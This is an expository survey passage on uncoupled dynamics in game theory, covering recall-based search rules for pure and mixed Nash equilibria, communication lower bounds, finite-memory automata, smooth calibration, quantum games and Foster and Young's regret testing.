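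To find the average wait, count the periods until the players have played (γ, γ) twice in a row. Let x be the expected number when the last two profiles differ and the latest is not (γ, γ). Let y be the number when they differ and the latest is (γ, γ), and z the number when the players have just repeated some other profile. Then:

- y = 1 + (8/9)x, because the players repeat (γ, γ) with probability 1/9 and otherwise resume the search.
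- z = 1 + (1/3)z + (2/3)x, because exactly one player is dissatisfied. That player repeats the same action with probability 1/3, and cannot produce (γ, γ) by moving alone.
- x = 1 + (1/9)y + (1/9)z + (7/9)x, because the next profile is equally likely to be any of the nine.

The second equation gives z = x + 1.5. Substituting for y and z in the third gives x = 23/18 + (80/81)x, so x = 103.5, y = 93 and z = 105.

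The players test wrong profiles in 13.5 of the 103.5 periods, and nine such profiles come up on average. They also reach (γ, γ) nine times on average and leave it eight of those times.

The extra recall does not make the search faster. In the version of the game without ties, the 2-recall rule takes about 96 periods on average starting from (α, α), compared with 24 for stay-or-randomise.

### How the wait grows

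In a game with one pure equilibrium, the average wait is roughly |A|², because the players have to play the equilibrium by chance in two consecutive periods. Testing adds little to this, since a dissatisfied player changes her action with probability at least one half, so a wrong profile delays the search by at most two periods on average. The total average wait is at most |A|² + 3|A|, which is 108 periods for the 3-by-3 game. A second equilibrium roughly halves the wait.

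Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 action profiles and need about a million periods, or 12 days at one period per second. Twenty such players need about 1.1 trillion periods, or 35,000 years.

### When one player remembers less

Hart and Mas-Colell credit Aniol Llorente with showing that one player can keep 1-recall if all the others have 2-recall. In the 3-by-3 game, player 1 can use stay-or-randomise while player 2 uses the 2-recall rule. From (α, α), player 2 may move to β, which makes player 1 dissatisfied, and both may then choose γ. Player 1 then stays at γ, and player 2 repeats γ with probability 1/3. The same game shows that the two players cannot both keep 1-recall.

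With three or more players, this result needs a restriction on ties. Suppose player 1 gets the same payoff at every profile. Any profile could then be the only pure equilibrium, depending on the others' payoffs, so under 1-recall she can never change her action. If the other two players face matching pennies payoffs unless she switches to a different action, play never reaches a pure equilibrium, however much those two remember.

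### Searching in a fixed order

Players who do not randomise can go through the profiles in a fixed order, which they can agree on in advance because it does not depend on payoffs. It is hard for them to track their position in the order because their only record is their own recent play. Jaggard and colleagues found a deterministic 3-recall rule that solves this problem and succeeds in games of every size. Let a, b and c be the last three profiles, with c the latest.

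| State | Condition | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| **Query** | b and c are the same | Each player keeps her action if it is a best reply, and otherwise switches to a best reply |
| **Move on** | a and b are the same, but c differs | They play the profile that follows a in the order |
| **Repeat** | Anything else | They play c again |

Suppose the players of the 3-by-3 game use alphabetical order and have just played (α, γ) twice. This is a query state. Player 1 is already best-replying, so he keeps α, while player 2 switches to his best reply, β. The last three profiles are now (α, γ), (α, γ) and (α, β), so both players can see that someone rejected (α, γ). They move on to the next profile in the order, (β, α). Since the last three profiles are all different, they repeat (β, α), which puts them in a query state again.

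Each rejected profile takes at most three periods, and the players reach their first query state within two, so the wait is at most 3|A| − 1 periods. Random search takes roughly |A|² periods on average. If the players start by repeating (α, α), they have played (γ, γ) twice after 23 more periods, although it comes last in the order. Twenty players with two actions each need at most 3.1 million periods, or about 36 days at one period per second.

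Under both rules, one mistake restarts the search. If player 1 mistakenly plays α at the equilibrium, the deterministic players see (γ, γ), (γ, γ) and (α, γ), as if she had rejected (γ, γ). They go through the whole order and return to the equilibrium after 25 periods. The random players take 103.5 periods on average to return.

With 2-recall, the players can't see whether they had repeated a profile before someone rejected it. Jaggard and colleagues solved this for games in which every player has at least four actions, by using the direction of each player's move. Each player's actions form a circle, and the order works like an odometer, so moving to the next profile takes each player forward by one step or none. A dissatisfied player answers a query by going back one step. The players then read the last two profiles as follows:

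- If nobody has moved except one step back, and at least one player has done so, they move on to the profile after the rejected one.
- If everyone has gone forward by zero, one or two steps, they query the latest profile.
- Otherwise they repeat it.

A player may go forward two steps because the first only undoes her earlier step back. Three actions are too few because, on a circle of three, two steps forward lead to the same action as one step back. With four or more actions, each rejected profile takes two periods.

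It is not known in general what happens under deterministic 2-recall when some player has only two or three actions. Jaggard and colleagues conjectured that for at least one size of game, no deterministic, uncoupled, 2-recall rule succeeds in every game. For any given size, this is a finite problem, because only the best replies matter. With two players and two actions each, a player has nine possible patterns of best replies and can use any of 65,536 tables for each pattern.

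### Search or learning?

These players do not learn in the ordinary sense. Under the random rule, a player may have earned less from one action than from another a thousand times and still choose between them at random. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, observed that all the known uncoupled dynamics that reach pure or approximate equilibria work by exhaustive search. A player who finds she is doing badly picks a random action rather than a better one. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, consider it implausible that people reach an equilibrium by exhaustive search or by agreeing on one beforehand.

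Hart and Mas-Colell call their strategies forms of exhaustive search, and contrast them with the "natural, adaptive, heuristic strategies" that lead to correlated equilibrium. They wanted to find out which restrictions make it impossible to reach a Nash equilibrium, not to describe behaviour. Even a weak requirement of adaptiveness can rule out convergence, as in Jordan's game, so they concluded that "exhaustive experimentation" appears to be key to reaching a Nash equilibrium.

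The objection is a good reason not to use the 2-recall rule as a model of how people learn, but it does not affect the theorem, which is about how much players need to remember. It leaves open whether a cleverer uncoupled rule, perhaps with unlimited recall, could avoid a long search.

### How much the players must communicate

Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How Long to Equilibrium?*, bound the time needed to find an equilibrium by counting bits. Uncoupled players can communicate only through their actions. A player with two actions conveys at most one bit per period, so n such players convey at most n bits per period. If finding an equilibrium requires B bits, it takes at least B/n periods, however much the players remember or compute. Conitzer and Sandholm had already connected communication to learning time for two-player games in 2004.

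The conference version, *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007), derives the bound for pure equilibria from a known problem. Two people each hold a subset of the same list and have to find out whether their subsets overlap. In the worst case, they must exchange as many bits as the list has items.

To turn this into a game, Hart and Mansour divide n players with two actions each into two teams and give each team a set of profiles. When the players choose a profile in a team's set, every member of that team gets 2. Otherwise, two of the team's members play matching pennies for a payoff of 1, and the rest get 0. A profile in both sets is an equilibrium because everyone gets the highest possible payoff. At any other profile, someone playing matching pennies would gain by switching. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when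 the two sets overlap. There are 2^n profiles, so the players must exchange at least 2^n bits, which takes at least 2^n/n periods, to find a pure equilibrium or establish that there is none.

The table compares this bound with the two search rules, for games with one pure equilibrium and two actions per player.

| Players | Random 2-recall rule, average | Deterministic 3-recall rule, at most | Lower bound for the worst game |
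|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 4,200 | 191 | 11 |
| 10 | about 1.05 million | 3,071 | 103 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 3.1 million | 52,429 |

Searching in a fixed order is thus within a factor of about 3n of the lower bound. The comparison is fair because, if play has not settled in time, a player who counts periods can conclude that there is no pure equilibrium. The bound in the table is for deterministic procedures, but Hart and Mansour report similar results for random ones.

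The difficulty comes only partly from having to establish that no equilibrium exists. Hart and Mansour also studied games in which any sequence of improving moves by one player at a time must end, so a pure equilibrium always exists. Even in these games, the number of bits grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2) if players may have four actions.

They also considered random games, in which a coin toss decides each best reply. The expected number of bits again grows like 2^n, but their proof relies on games with no pure equilibrium, so it does not show how quickly players could succeed in a typical game that has one. Johnston and colleagues compare such games to typical inputs for the simplex algorithm, which is slow in the worst case but usually fast. Their theorem is about whether play converges and does not address how long it takes.

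For exact mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour extended Jordan's game to n players. Player 1's equilibrium probability depends on an average of 2^(n−2) numbers in player 2's payoff function, each of which is either 0 or the reciprocal of a prime. The primes are all different, so every combination gives a different average and a different equilibrium probability for player 1. She therefore has to receive at least 2^(n−2) bits.

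Reaching a correlated equilibrium takes far less communication, although the payoff functions are just as large. In Hart and Mansour's procedure, all players privately run the same algorithm. At each step it produces a mixed action for every player, and each player announces her expected payoff. The number of bits grows only polynomially with the number of players and the length of the payoffs. The exponential bounds therefore come from requiring a Nash equilibrium, not just from the amount of private information.

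### Approximate equilibria

Hart and Mansour could not extend their bounds to approximate equilibria. Their proofs used games that have no pure equilibrium or whose mixed equilibria take many bits to describe, whereas an approximate equilibrium with a short description always exists.

Babichenko and Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some constant ε > 0, n uncoupled players with two actions each need a number of periods exponential in n to reach an ε-equilibrium in the worst case. This holds even if a small share of the players may do anything. For two players with N actions each, they showed that the number of bits the players must exchange grows at least as fast as some power of N. Göös and Rubinstein raised this bound to nearly N², which is about the number of bits one player needs to announce her entire payoff matrix. These bounds do not depend on unproved assumptions about computation,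 unlike the results of Biggar and colleagues.

The proofs start with a path through a large network, and the task is to find where it ends. The two players must combine their private information to learn which way the path goes at any node. The proofs then encode the path in a continuous function that maps points to points. The only points it barely moves are near an end of the path. In the resulting game, the first player wants to choose the same point as the second, and the second wants to choose the point to which the function sends the first player's choice. In an approximate equilibrium, both choices must be close to a point that the function barely moves, which reveals an end of the path.

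The hardness depends on ε being small. With payoffs between 0 and 1, two players can find a 0.382-equilibrium by exchanging a number of bits that grows only as a power of log N. They can also find an approximate correlated equilibrium more easily, with about N log N bits. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) shows a similar gap in the number of payoff entries that an algorithm has to look up.

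Checking a proposed equilibrium, by contrast, takes only a constant number of bits, as Babichenko and Rubinstein point out, because each of the two players need only answer yes or no. The 2-recall rule shows this difference even in the 3-by-3 game, where it uses 13.5 of its 103.5 periods to test wrong profiles and nearly all the rest to search. The lower bounds imply that every uncoupled rule must search for a long time in some large games. But these are worst-case results, and Babichenko, Göös and Rubinstein designed the games in the proofs to be hard.

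## Mixed equilibria: long recall compared with internal memory

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. Whenever a profile repeats, one player wants to switch, so players who follow the 2-recall rule search forever. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability one half, and it is impossible to tell from a single profile whether they are doing so.

Players see and remember only actions, so they cannot tell from last period's play whether everyone used the equilibrium mixture. They have to represent the mixture by how often they choose each action over several periods, for example by choosing heads in 20 periods out of 40. Hart and Mas-Colell worked out in 2006 how much players can achieve this way.

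### Writing a mixture into a block of play

Their simplest rule uses blocks of K periods and a recall of 2K, so players can see whether they have played the same block twice. A block can only represent probabilities that are multiples of 1/K, so the rule aims for an approximate equilibrium. Each player does the following:

- If the last K profiles repeat the K before them in the same order, she compares her own frequencies in the block with everyone else's. If she could gain at most 2ε by changing hers, she continues the cycle by playing the action she played K periods ago.
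- In every other case, she picks uniformly at random from all her actions.

With K = 1 and no tolerance for error, this is the 2-recall rule, and the proof is similar. Once the players have repeated a block that passes everyone's test, they cycle through it forever. From any other state, they have a positive chance of playing a suitable block twice in a row, so they eventually do. Each player's marginal frequencies then converge to her part of a 2ε-equilibrium.

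The length of the block depends on how much rounding the players can tolerate. If no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, K only needs to be at least M · Σ|A_i|/ε, where |A_i| is player i's number of actions. With two players, two actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1, K = 40 is enough. Changing one player's probability by 1/40 changes any expected payoff by at most 0.05, so changing both changes it by at most 0.1. If the players round an exact equilibrium to multiples of 1/40, a player's own payoff may fall by up to 0.1 and the payoff from her best alternative may rise by up to 0.1, so the rounded strategies form a 0.2-equilibrium.

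The players then need a recall of 80 periods, and the Markov chain has 4^80 states, or about 1.5 × 10^48. While they choose at random, each profile matches the one 40 periods earlier with probability 1/4, and they need 40 matches in a row. This takes about 1.6 × 10^24 periods on average, or 50 million years at a billion periods per second. In matching pennies most blocks would pass the test, so the players spend nearly all of this time waiting for a block to repeat by chance.

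Longer blocks also affect which equilibrium the players find. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the rule is more likely to reach equilibria with more mixing, because more blocks represent them. In the coordination game with K = 40, about 1.9 × 10^22 blocks have each player choosing L exactly half the time, but only one has both players choosing L throughout. Players with 80-period recall will therefore almost always settle near the mixed equilibrium, where they earn about half as much as at the pure equilibrium they would have reached with the 2-recall rule.

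### Cycles that move in step

The test compares marginal frequencies, as if the players were randomising independently, but once they start cycling they repeat a fixed sequence of action pairs. Suppose K = 2 in matching pennies, and the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser 0. If the tolerance is below one half, a block passes the test only if each player has chosen heads once and tails once. The players then either match in both periods or mismatch in both, so one of them wins every round. The loser still accepts the block because his frequencies are a best reply to the other player's, even though his action is not a best reply to hers in any round.

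Hart and Mas-Colell solve this by adding random delays. Recall is now 3K, with K greater than 2, so the record has room for three repetitions of a cycle. Once the players have settled on a suitable cycle, each of them does the following:

- If her last 3K actions are exactly three repetitions of her cycle, she tosses a coin. On heads she continues the cycle, and on tails she repeats her last action, which puts her one period behind.
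- If her record already contains a delay, she continues the cycle and does not add another.

A player whose cycle is H, H, T, T might play H, H, T, T, T, H, H, T, T, where the third T in a row is a delay. The players can't store the fact that it was a delay, so they have to recognise it from the actions alone. With three repetitions and at most one delay, they can always identify the cycle from the record of play.

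Because the players delay independently, their cycles drift relative to each other. In the long run, each pair of actions from the two cycles is played as often as if the players were randomising independently. The joint frequencies of play therefore converge to those of an approximate equilibrium.

The delays slightly change the frequencies, and the proof guarantees only a 6ε-equilibrium. To guarantee a 0.2-equilibrium in the earlier example, ε has to be 1/30. K is then 120, recall is 360 periods, and there are about 10^217 states.

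Hart and Mas-Colell note that the players could get the right joint frequencies without random delays, by mixing their actions in a fixed pattern over longer blocks. With random delays, the probability of each profile in a single future period also converges to its probability in the approximate equilibrium as that period gets more distant, even for an observer who knows everything up to the period in which the players settled on their cycles.

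Unlike this observer, a player who remembers the last 3K periods knows where she is in her cycle, so she either plays a particular action for certain or tosses a coin between two. Her behaviour probabilities are always 0, 1/2 or 1, whatever the equilibrium probabilities are. The players imitate a mixed equilibrium over time but do not play it in any given period.

### Why finite recall cannot make the probabilities converge

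Hart and Mas-Colell proved that, for every small enough ε, no uncoupled, stationary rule with finite recall guarantees that the behaviour probabilities converge to an ε-equilibrium in every game. The proof compares two games in which player 1 has the same payoffs, and matching pennies can be one of them.

Player 1 gets 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. In matching pennies, player 2 gets 1 for mismatching and 0 otherwise. In the other game, he gets 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever player 1 does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads. With ε = 0.1, the two games require very different behaviour from player 1:

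| | Player 1's probability of heads in any 0.1-equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Matching pennies** | Between 0.38 and 0.62 |
| **Player 2 always prefers heads** | At least 0.875 |

Suppose that some uncoupled, stationary, m-recall rule makes the behaviour probabilities converge to a 0.1-equilibrium in both games. The contradiction comes from what player 1 does when both players have chosen heads in each of the last m periods:

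1. In matching pennies, each player eventually chooses heads with a probability of at least about 0.38 in every period. A run of m periods in which both choose heads is therefore certain to happen again and again, however large m is.
2. After each such run, player 1's record is the same. Since her rule is stationary, she chooses heads with the same probability c each time. Her behaviour probabilities converge, so c must be between 0.38 and 0.62.
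3. In the other game, both players eventually choose heads most of the time, so the same runs also keep occurring. By the same reasoning, player 1's probability of heads after such a run must be at least 0.875.
4. Since the rule is uncoupled and player 1 has the same payoffs in both games, that probability must again be c. It cannot be both at most 0.62 and at least 0.875.

Longer recall makes the misleading runs rarer but does not prevent them, because players who randomise will eventually produce every possible record, including one that looks exactly like the equilibrium of a different game. With m = 80, players who choose heads half the time produce a misleading run about once every 10^48 periods. The rule with random delays avoids this problem because its players do not actually randomise between heads and tails. Once they have settled on cycles that contain both actions, they never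 choose heads for 3K periods in a row.

### Memory that can keep an old record

A player with unlimited recall would not be misled by 80 heads in a row if she had seen a million periods of balanced play before them. She needs to remember only that the earlier play was balanced, which is possible with finite memory but not with finite recall.

A finite-memory strategy is one that a machine with finitely many internal states can carry out. The current state determines the player's mixed action, and the next state depends on the current state and the profile just played. An m-recall strategy is the special case in which the state is always the list of the last m profiles, so each update adds the newest profile and drops the oldest. A general machine can keep an old profile and ignore a new one, so, as Talebi notes, the periods it draws on can lie further and further in the past.

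Under m-recall, a player must behave identically after any two histories that agree in the last m periods, whereas under finite memory she must do so only if both histories have led her machine to the same state. The machine that punishes forever after one defection needs only two states, but no rule with finite recall can replace it. To compare the two kinds of rule, Hart and Mas-Colell measure memory by the number of profiles it can hold, so a machine with R-memory has |A|^R states.

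They found that a memory of 2K + 1 profiles is enough to make the behaviour probabilities converge to an approximate equilibrium in every game with bounded payoffs. The players first search for a suitable block, much as before:

- While no block has just repeated, everyone picks at random.
- When a block of K profiles has just repeated, each player tests it. If she accepts it, she continues the cycle for one more period. If she rejects it, she must play some other action.
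- If the next profile continues the cycle, everyone has accepted. The players then stop updating their memories. In every later period, each of them randomises with the frequencies in the stored block.

The extra profile in memory records the result of the vote. A player who rejects the block must change her action, because repeating it by chance would look like acceptance and fix the wrong mixture forever. Under the 2-recall rule, by contrast, a dissatisfied player who repeats her action by chance does no harm.

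In the earlier example with K = 40, the machine holds 81 profiles, only one more than the players needed under finite recall. But the players now play a 0.2-equilibrium in every period after they stop searching. They randomise independently, so the joint frequencies also converge, without delays. Eighty heads in a row no longer mislead player 1, because they don't change the block stored in her machine. In matching pennies that block shows both players choosing heads about half the time, and in the other game it shows them nearly always choosing heads.

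Because the record is frozen, player 1 would never respond if player 2's payoffs changed after the search ended. If a fault put a wrong block into the frozen memories, the players would keep using it. The rule works only if the players start in the search phase, so it is not self-stabilising, unlike a successful stationary finite-recall rule.

The enormous number of states comes from storing the mixture as a list of past profiles. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, describe a search that needs far fewer states, which Yakov Babichenko suggested to them. The players agree in advance on a list of mixed-action profiles fine enough to include an approximate equilibrium of every game. They also agree on one action for each player to mean "yes". They go through the list one profile per period, and each player plays her "yes" action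 if her part of the profile is nearly a best reply to the rest. Once everyone has said yes to a profile, they play it forever.

For two players with two actions each, a list of all pairs of mixtures whose probabilities are multiples of 1/40 has 41 × 41, or 1,681, entries. The search therefore takes at most 1,681 periods instead of about 10^24. Each machine needs at most 3,362 states, because each entry needs one state for testing it and one for playing it. The players don't have to express the mixture in their actions, because their machines already hold the list.

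This method still becomes impractical with many players. For ten players with two actions each, the same bound gives K = 200 and a list of about 10^23 entries. This is consistent with the exponential lower bounds on communication, which apply however much the players remember.

### How few states are enough for a pure equilibrium?

Internal memory also saves space when the goal is a pure equilibrium. In a game with two players and three actions each, the 2-recall rule requires a machine with 81 states, one for each pair of profiles. Babichenko (2010), in *Uncoupled automata and pure Nash equilibria*, showed that one player needs only three states and the other only four.

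Player 1's machine has one state for each action and follows stay-or-randomise. Player 2 also has one state for each action, plus a search state. When his action is not a best reply, he enters the search state. There he plays a random action, then moves to one of his four states at random.

In the 3-by-3 game where every 1-recall rule fails, (γ, γ) is the only pure equilibrium. Suppose player 1 plays α and player 2 plays γ. Player 1 is content, and player 2 enters the search state. If player 2 then happens to play β, player 1 is no longer best-replying, so both players move at random and may both play γ.

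At that moment player 2 was playing β, his best reply to α, so a 1-recall player in his position could never change his action. Player 2's machine distinguishes playing β in the search state from having settled on β, even though player 1 sees the same action either way. From (α, α), these machines reach the equilibrium in 83 periods on average despite their smaller memory, compared with 103.5 for the 2-recall rule.

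Three states per player would not be enough. In a game where each of a player's actions is sometimes a best reply, her machine needs, for each action, a state in which she plays it for certain and keeps playing it while it is a best reply. Otherwise play could not settle on an equilibrium containing that action. With three actions and only three states, the machine has one such state per action and no others. She therefore never changes her action while it is a best reply, so her rule fails in the 3-by-3 game, as 1-recall rules do.

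Babichenko distinguished machines by whether they change state at random or deterministically, and by whether the player may randomise over actions within a state. The table shows how many states per player are enough to guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

| Changes of state | Actions within a state | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Pure or mixed | One per action, plus one extra for one of the players | Two per action |
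| Deterministic | Mixed | One per action, plus 2 | Two per action, plus 3 |
| Deterministic | Pure | About four per action | Of the order of a + n log n, for n players with at most a actions each |

The two-player entry for random changes of state is the smallest possible, because |A_1| and |A_2| states are not enough. Babichenko proved that with four or more players, no rule always succeeds if every player, or every player but one, has fewer than 2|A_i| states. The deterministic sizes are known to be enough, but smaller machines might also work.

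With three or more players, one extra search state is no longer enough. Each player has two states per action, which differ only in a label. The players form a circle, and the label is a guess about whether the next player is using her first action. A player stays in her state only if she is best-replying and her guess is right. Otherwise she moves to a random state. A player who moves at random can make the previous player's guess wrong, so that player starts moving at random too, and this can spread around the circle until everyone is doing so. This prevents play from getting stuck with most players content and never moving.

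The difference in machine size grows quickly with the number of players. If ten players have two actions each, each player's machine would need about a million states to follow the 2-recall rule, but only four with Babichenko's labels.

Even when a machine changes state deterministically, its next state can depend on an action that its player chose at random. This is why removing random changes of state requires only two or three extra states if the player may still randomise over actions.

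If nothing is random, the machines have to search the action profiles systematically without storing a list of them. Babichenko gives each player a cycle through her own actions, with a different prime number of steps for each player, and fills the spare steps by repeating an action. If all players advance together, they visit every profile before the joint cycle repeats. For example, two players with cycles of three and five steps pass through all 15 combinations. At each step, the players test the current profile and use their actions to signal if someone rejects it.

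### Best-replying to a shared forecast

Players following these rules search for an equilibrium by trying one candidate after another. Foster and Hart found a different approach, in which players forecast each other's actions and respond to the forecasts. It relies on calibration, a standard for judging forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 30 per cent chance, and the same holds for every other probability she uses.

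No deterministic forecaster can guarantee meeting this standard against an opponent who controls the weather. The opponent can calculate each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. A forecaster who randomises can meet the standard, provided the opponent has to act before seeing the forecast.

Foster and Hart relaxed the standard by grouping nearby forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 30.01 per cent on 200 days, and it rains on 10 of them. She says 29.99 per cent on another 100 days, and it rains on 80 of them. She is badly calibrated, but it rained on 30 per cent of all 300 days, so she is smoothly calibrated. Against the hostile opponent she can alternate between 49.99 and 50.01 per cent. It then rains every other day, which roughly matches her forecasts.

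A deterministic forecaster can be smoothly calibrated whatever the opponent does. The forecaster's procedure can also be stationary, have finite recall, and use only finitely many different forecasts.

To apply this to games, all players run the same procedure, which forecasts a mixed action for each of them. Each player plays a near-best reply to the forecast, using only her own payoffs. Her reply must change gradually as the forecast changes. In matching pennies, for example, player 1's probability of heads might rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast for player 2 rises from 45 to 55 per cent heads. Within that range, each of her actions has an expected payoff within 0.1 of the best.

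If the forecast is c, the players respond with a profile of mixed actions g(c). Whenever the forecast is close to c, their response is close to g(c), so smooth calibration requires g(c) to be close to c in most periods. The players are then nearly best-replying to their actual play, which is therefore an approximate equilibrium. Foster and Hart proved that, for any ε, suitable versions of this rule produce an ε-equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − ε of periods in the long run.

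The forecasting procedure has finite recall, but the players' rule in the game has only finite memory, of size 2R. To produce the next forecast, the procedure needs the last R forecasts as well as the last R profiles. The players never play the forecasts, so the forecasts don't appear in the public record, and each player has to store them. An action can keep influencing the stored forecasts more than R periods after it was played. Foster and Hart point out that the rule would have finite recall if an extra player with constant payoffs announced each forecast by playing it.

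Their guarantee is also weaker than convergence, because play may keep leaving equilibrium in a small share of periods. The argument against finite recall doesn't rule out this weaker guarantee, since a misleading run of heads could be rare enough to fall within that share.

All players must also have the same forecast. Foster and Hart therefore need a deterministic procedure, since players who randomised separately could get different forecasts. They suggest that a central statistics office could announce a random forecast instead. In an older procedure by Foster and Rakesh Vohra, each player makes her own calibrated forecasts, and play leads only to correlated equilibria. Foster and Hart see this contrast as an example of the Coordination Conservation Law, since a shared forecast is a form of coordination.

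Players who best-reply to forecasts behave more like people who are learning than players who pick actions at random do. But the difficulty now lies in making the forecast. In every period the procedure must solve a fixed-point problem to find a forecast that agrees with its own prediction of what will follow. Foster and Hart note that smoothly calibrated procedures can find approximate fixed points of any continuous function, and so must in general be more complex than ordinary calibrated ones. They connect this complexity with PPAD, the class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium.

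### How much memory quantum players need

The amount of memory also matters in the quantum games of Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, even though one player's best action never changes. Alice and Bob each control a qubit, the simplest quantum system, whose pure states correspond to the points on a sphere. The same point is always Bob's best choice, and Alice wants to be at the mirror image of Bob's point in a fixed plane. She could easily do this if she knew the coordinates of Bob's point, but she receives only a physical copy of his state, and no physical device can turn an unknown state into its mirror image.

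In the four games used to show that no memoryless rule works, Bob has four different targets. Three lie in the mirror plane, so they are their own mirror images, and the fourth lies outside it. Alice's payoffs are the same in all four games, so an uncoupled rule must treat her identically in each. If the rule keeps her in place at all four equilibria, it must discard Bob's copy and never change her state, wherever she starts. A 1-recall player who is best-replying is stuck for a similar reason but, unlike Alice, can still move when not best-replying.

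Alice can solve these games with two bits of memory by guessing the target and testing the guess. A wrong guess fails each test with probability at least one half, so she finds the right target within six rounds on average. With L possible targets, she needs about log₂ L bits to store her guess.

The memory grows much more slowly than the possible waiting time. With ten qubits per player, there are about a million targets. Alice needs only 20 bits of memory, but the bound on her average wait is about 2.1 million rounds. Similarly, a few states can be enough for Babichenko's machines to carry out a very long search.

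No finite memory, classical or quantum, is enough if Bob's target can be any point on the sphere. For every rule Alice might use, there is some target for which her state does not converge to the right answer, even though Bob plays that target in every round.

With finite memory, Alice's error against a fixed target either does not go to zero or eventually shrinks exponentially. If it went to zero for every target, one could use her rule to build a device that finds the mirror image of any unknown state with exponentially small error. But Vladimír Bužek, Mark Hillery and Reinhard Werner had shown that a device given N copies of an unknown state cannot produce the opposite point on the sphere with an average error below 1/(N + 2). The opposite point differs from the mirror image only by a fixed rotation, so the same limit applies to finding the mirror image. An exponentially shrinking error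 would eventually fall below this limit, so Alice's error cannot go to zero for every target.

This result assumes that Bob keeps playing his target once he has reached it. Without that assumption, he could help Alice by first playing the mirror image of his target. She could copy it and keep playing it while he moved to his target, and both would be in equilibrium within two rounds. The rule would be formally uncoupled, but Bob's first action would have shown Alice what to play, much as players can use early actions to signal their payoffs.

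The result is also about exact convergence, whereas Hart and Mas-Colell's finite-memory rule reaches only approximate equilibria. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong leave open whether Alice could get close to the right answer for every target with finite memory.

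## Players who see only their own payoffs

Many people and machines know much less than an uncoupled player does. Commuters know how long their own journeys took, but not which routes other people chose or how long another route would have taken. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) gives the example of a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it and engineers lack an accurate model of how one turbine's settings affect another's power.

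A rule is completely uncoupled if each player's mixed action in period t depends only on her own past actions, a_i(1), …, a_i(t − 1), and the payoffs she received for them, u_i(a(1)), …, u_i(a(t − 1)). Talebi points out that such a player doesn't know how many other players there are.

Unlike an uncoupled player, a completely uncoupled player doesn't see the others' actions or know her own payoff function. In the coordination game, an uncoupled player who chose L and got 0 knows that R would have earned 1, but a completely uncoupled player knows only that L earned 0. To find out what R earns, she has to play it, and by then the other player may have changed his action. She therefore can't check whether she is best-replying, which stay-or-randomise and the 2-recall rule both require, and she can't see whether a profile has repeated.

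### Three names and a fourth

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, called such rules "radically uncoupled", and Young later also used "payoff-based". Both terms mean the same as "completely uncoupled".

"Strongly uncoupled" is a different restriction, introduced in *Near-optimal no-regret algorithms for zero-sum games* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, 2011). A no-regret rule gives a player a long-run average payoff at least as high as her best single action would have earned. Because ordinary uncoupledness restricts nothing in two-player zero-sum games, strong uncoupledness also hides a player's own payoff function. Under the definition in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025), a player sees neither her opponent's strategy nor how many actions he has, but after each round she learns the expected payoff of each of her actions against his mixed action. If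 he plays L with probability 0.6 in the coordination game, she sees 0.6 for L and 0.4 for R, whichever she played.

| | Own payoff function | Others' actions | What her other actions would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uncoupled** | Known | Seen | She can calculate it |
| **Strongly uncoupled** | Unknown | Unseen | She sees it after each round |
| **Completely uncoupled** | Unknown | Unseen | Unknown |

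*Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013) adds two conditions to strong uncoupledness. Players may store only a constant number of payoff vectors, and they may not use "funny bit arithmetic", presumably because they could otherwise hide messages in the last decimal places of their probabilities.

Completely uncoupled players can still reach correlated equilibria. Talebi describes a version of regret matching, also by Hart and Mas-Colell, in which a player estimates her regrets from her own payoffs. To estimate what action k would have earned in the periods when she played j, she takes her payoffs from the periods when she played k and weights each one by her probability of playing j divided by her probability of playing k. If those probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, each payoff from k counts nine times.

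### Regret testing

Foster and Young's rule finds approximate Nash equilibria by a similar kind of sampling. It divides time into days of s periods, and a player keeps the same mixed action for a whole day. Foster and Young picture the mixed action as a hat containing h tickets, each with an action written on it. With ten tickets and two actions, there are 11 possible hats. Each player does the following:

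1. In most periods, she draws a ticket from her hat, plays the action on it and puts the ticket back.
2. With a small probability λ, a telephone call distracts her, and she picks an action uniformly at random instead.
3. At the end of the day, she calculates her average payoff in the periods without calls. For each action, she also calculates her average payoff when she picked it during a call.
4. If some action did better during calls than her hat did without them, by more than a tolerance τ, she picks a new hat at random. Every hat must have a positive probability. Otherwise she keeps her hat for another day.

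Suppose a day in the coordination game has 10,000 periods, λ is 2 per cent and τ is 0.1. Nine tenths of player 1's tickets are marked L, but player 2 chooses R in 80 per cent of periods. Player 1 earns about 0.26 on average when she draws from her hat. She picks R during about 100 calls and earns about 0.8 on average in those periods. The difference of 0.54 exceeds the tolerance, so she picks a new hat.

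Now suppose both players choose L half the time, which is an equilibrium. Player 1's actions earn the same on average, but she has only about 100 calls of each to judge by. On roughly one day in twenty, one action will seem more than 0.1 better, and she will abandon the equilibrium by mistake. If the day is ten times as long, the chance of this mistake falls below one in a billion.

Foster and Young proved that for any finite two-player game and any ε > 0, the parameters of their rule can be chosen so that the players' behaviour probabilities form an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late date. The result therefore covers more than the long-run frequencies of play. But it isn't convergence, because a run of bad luck can always make the players leave the ε-equilibrium.

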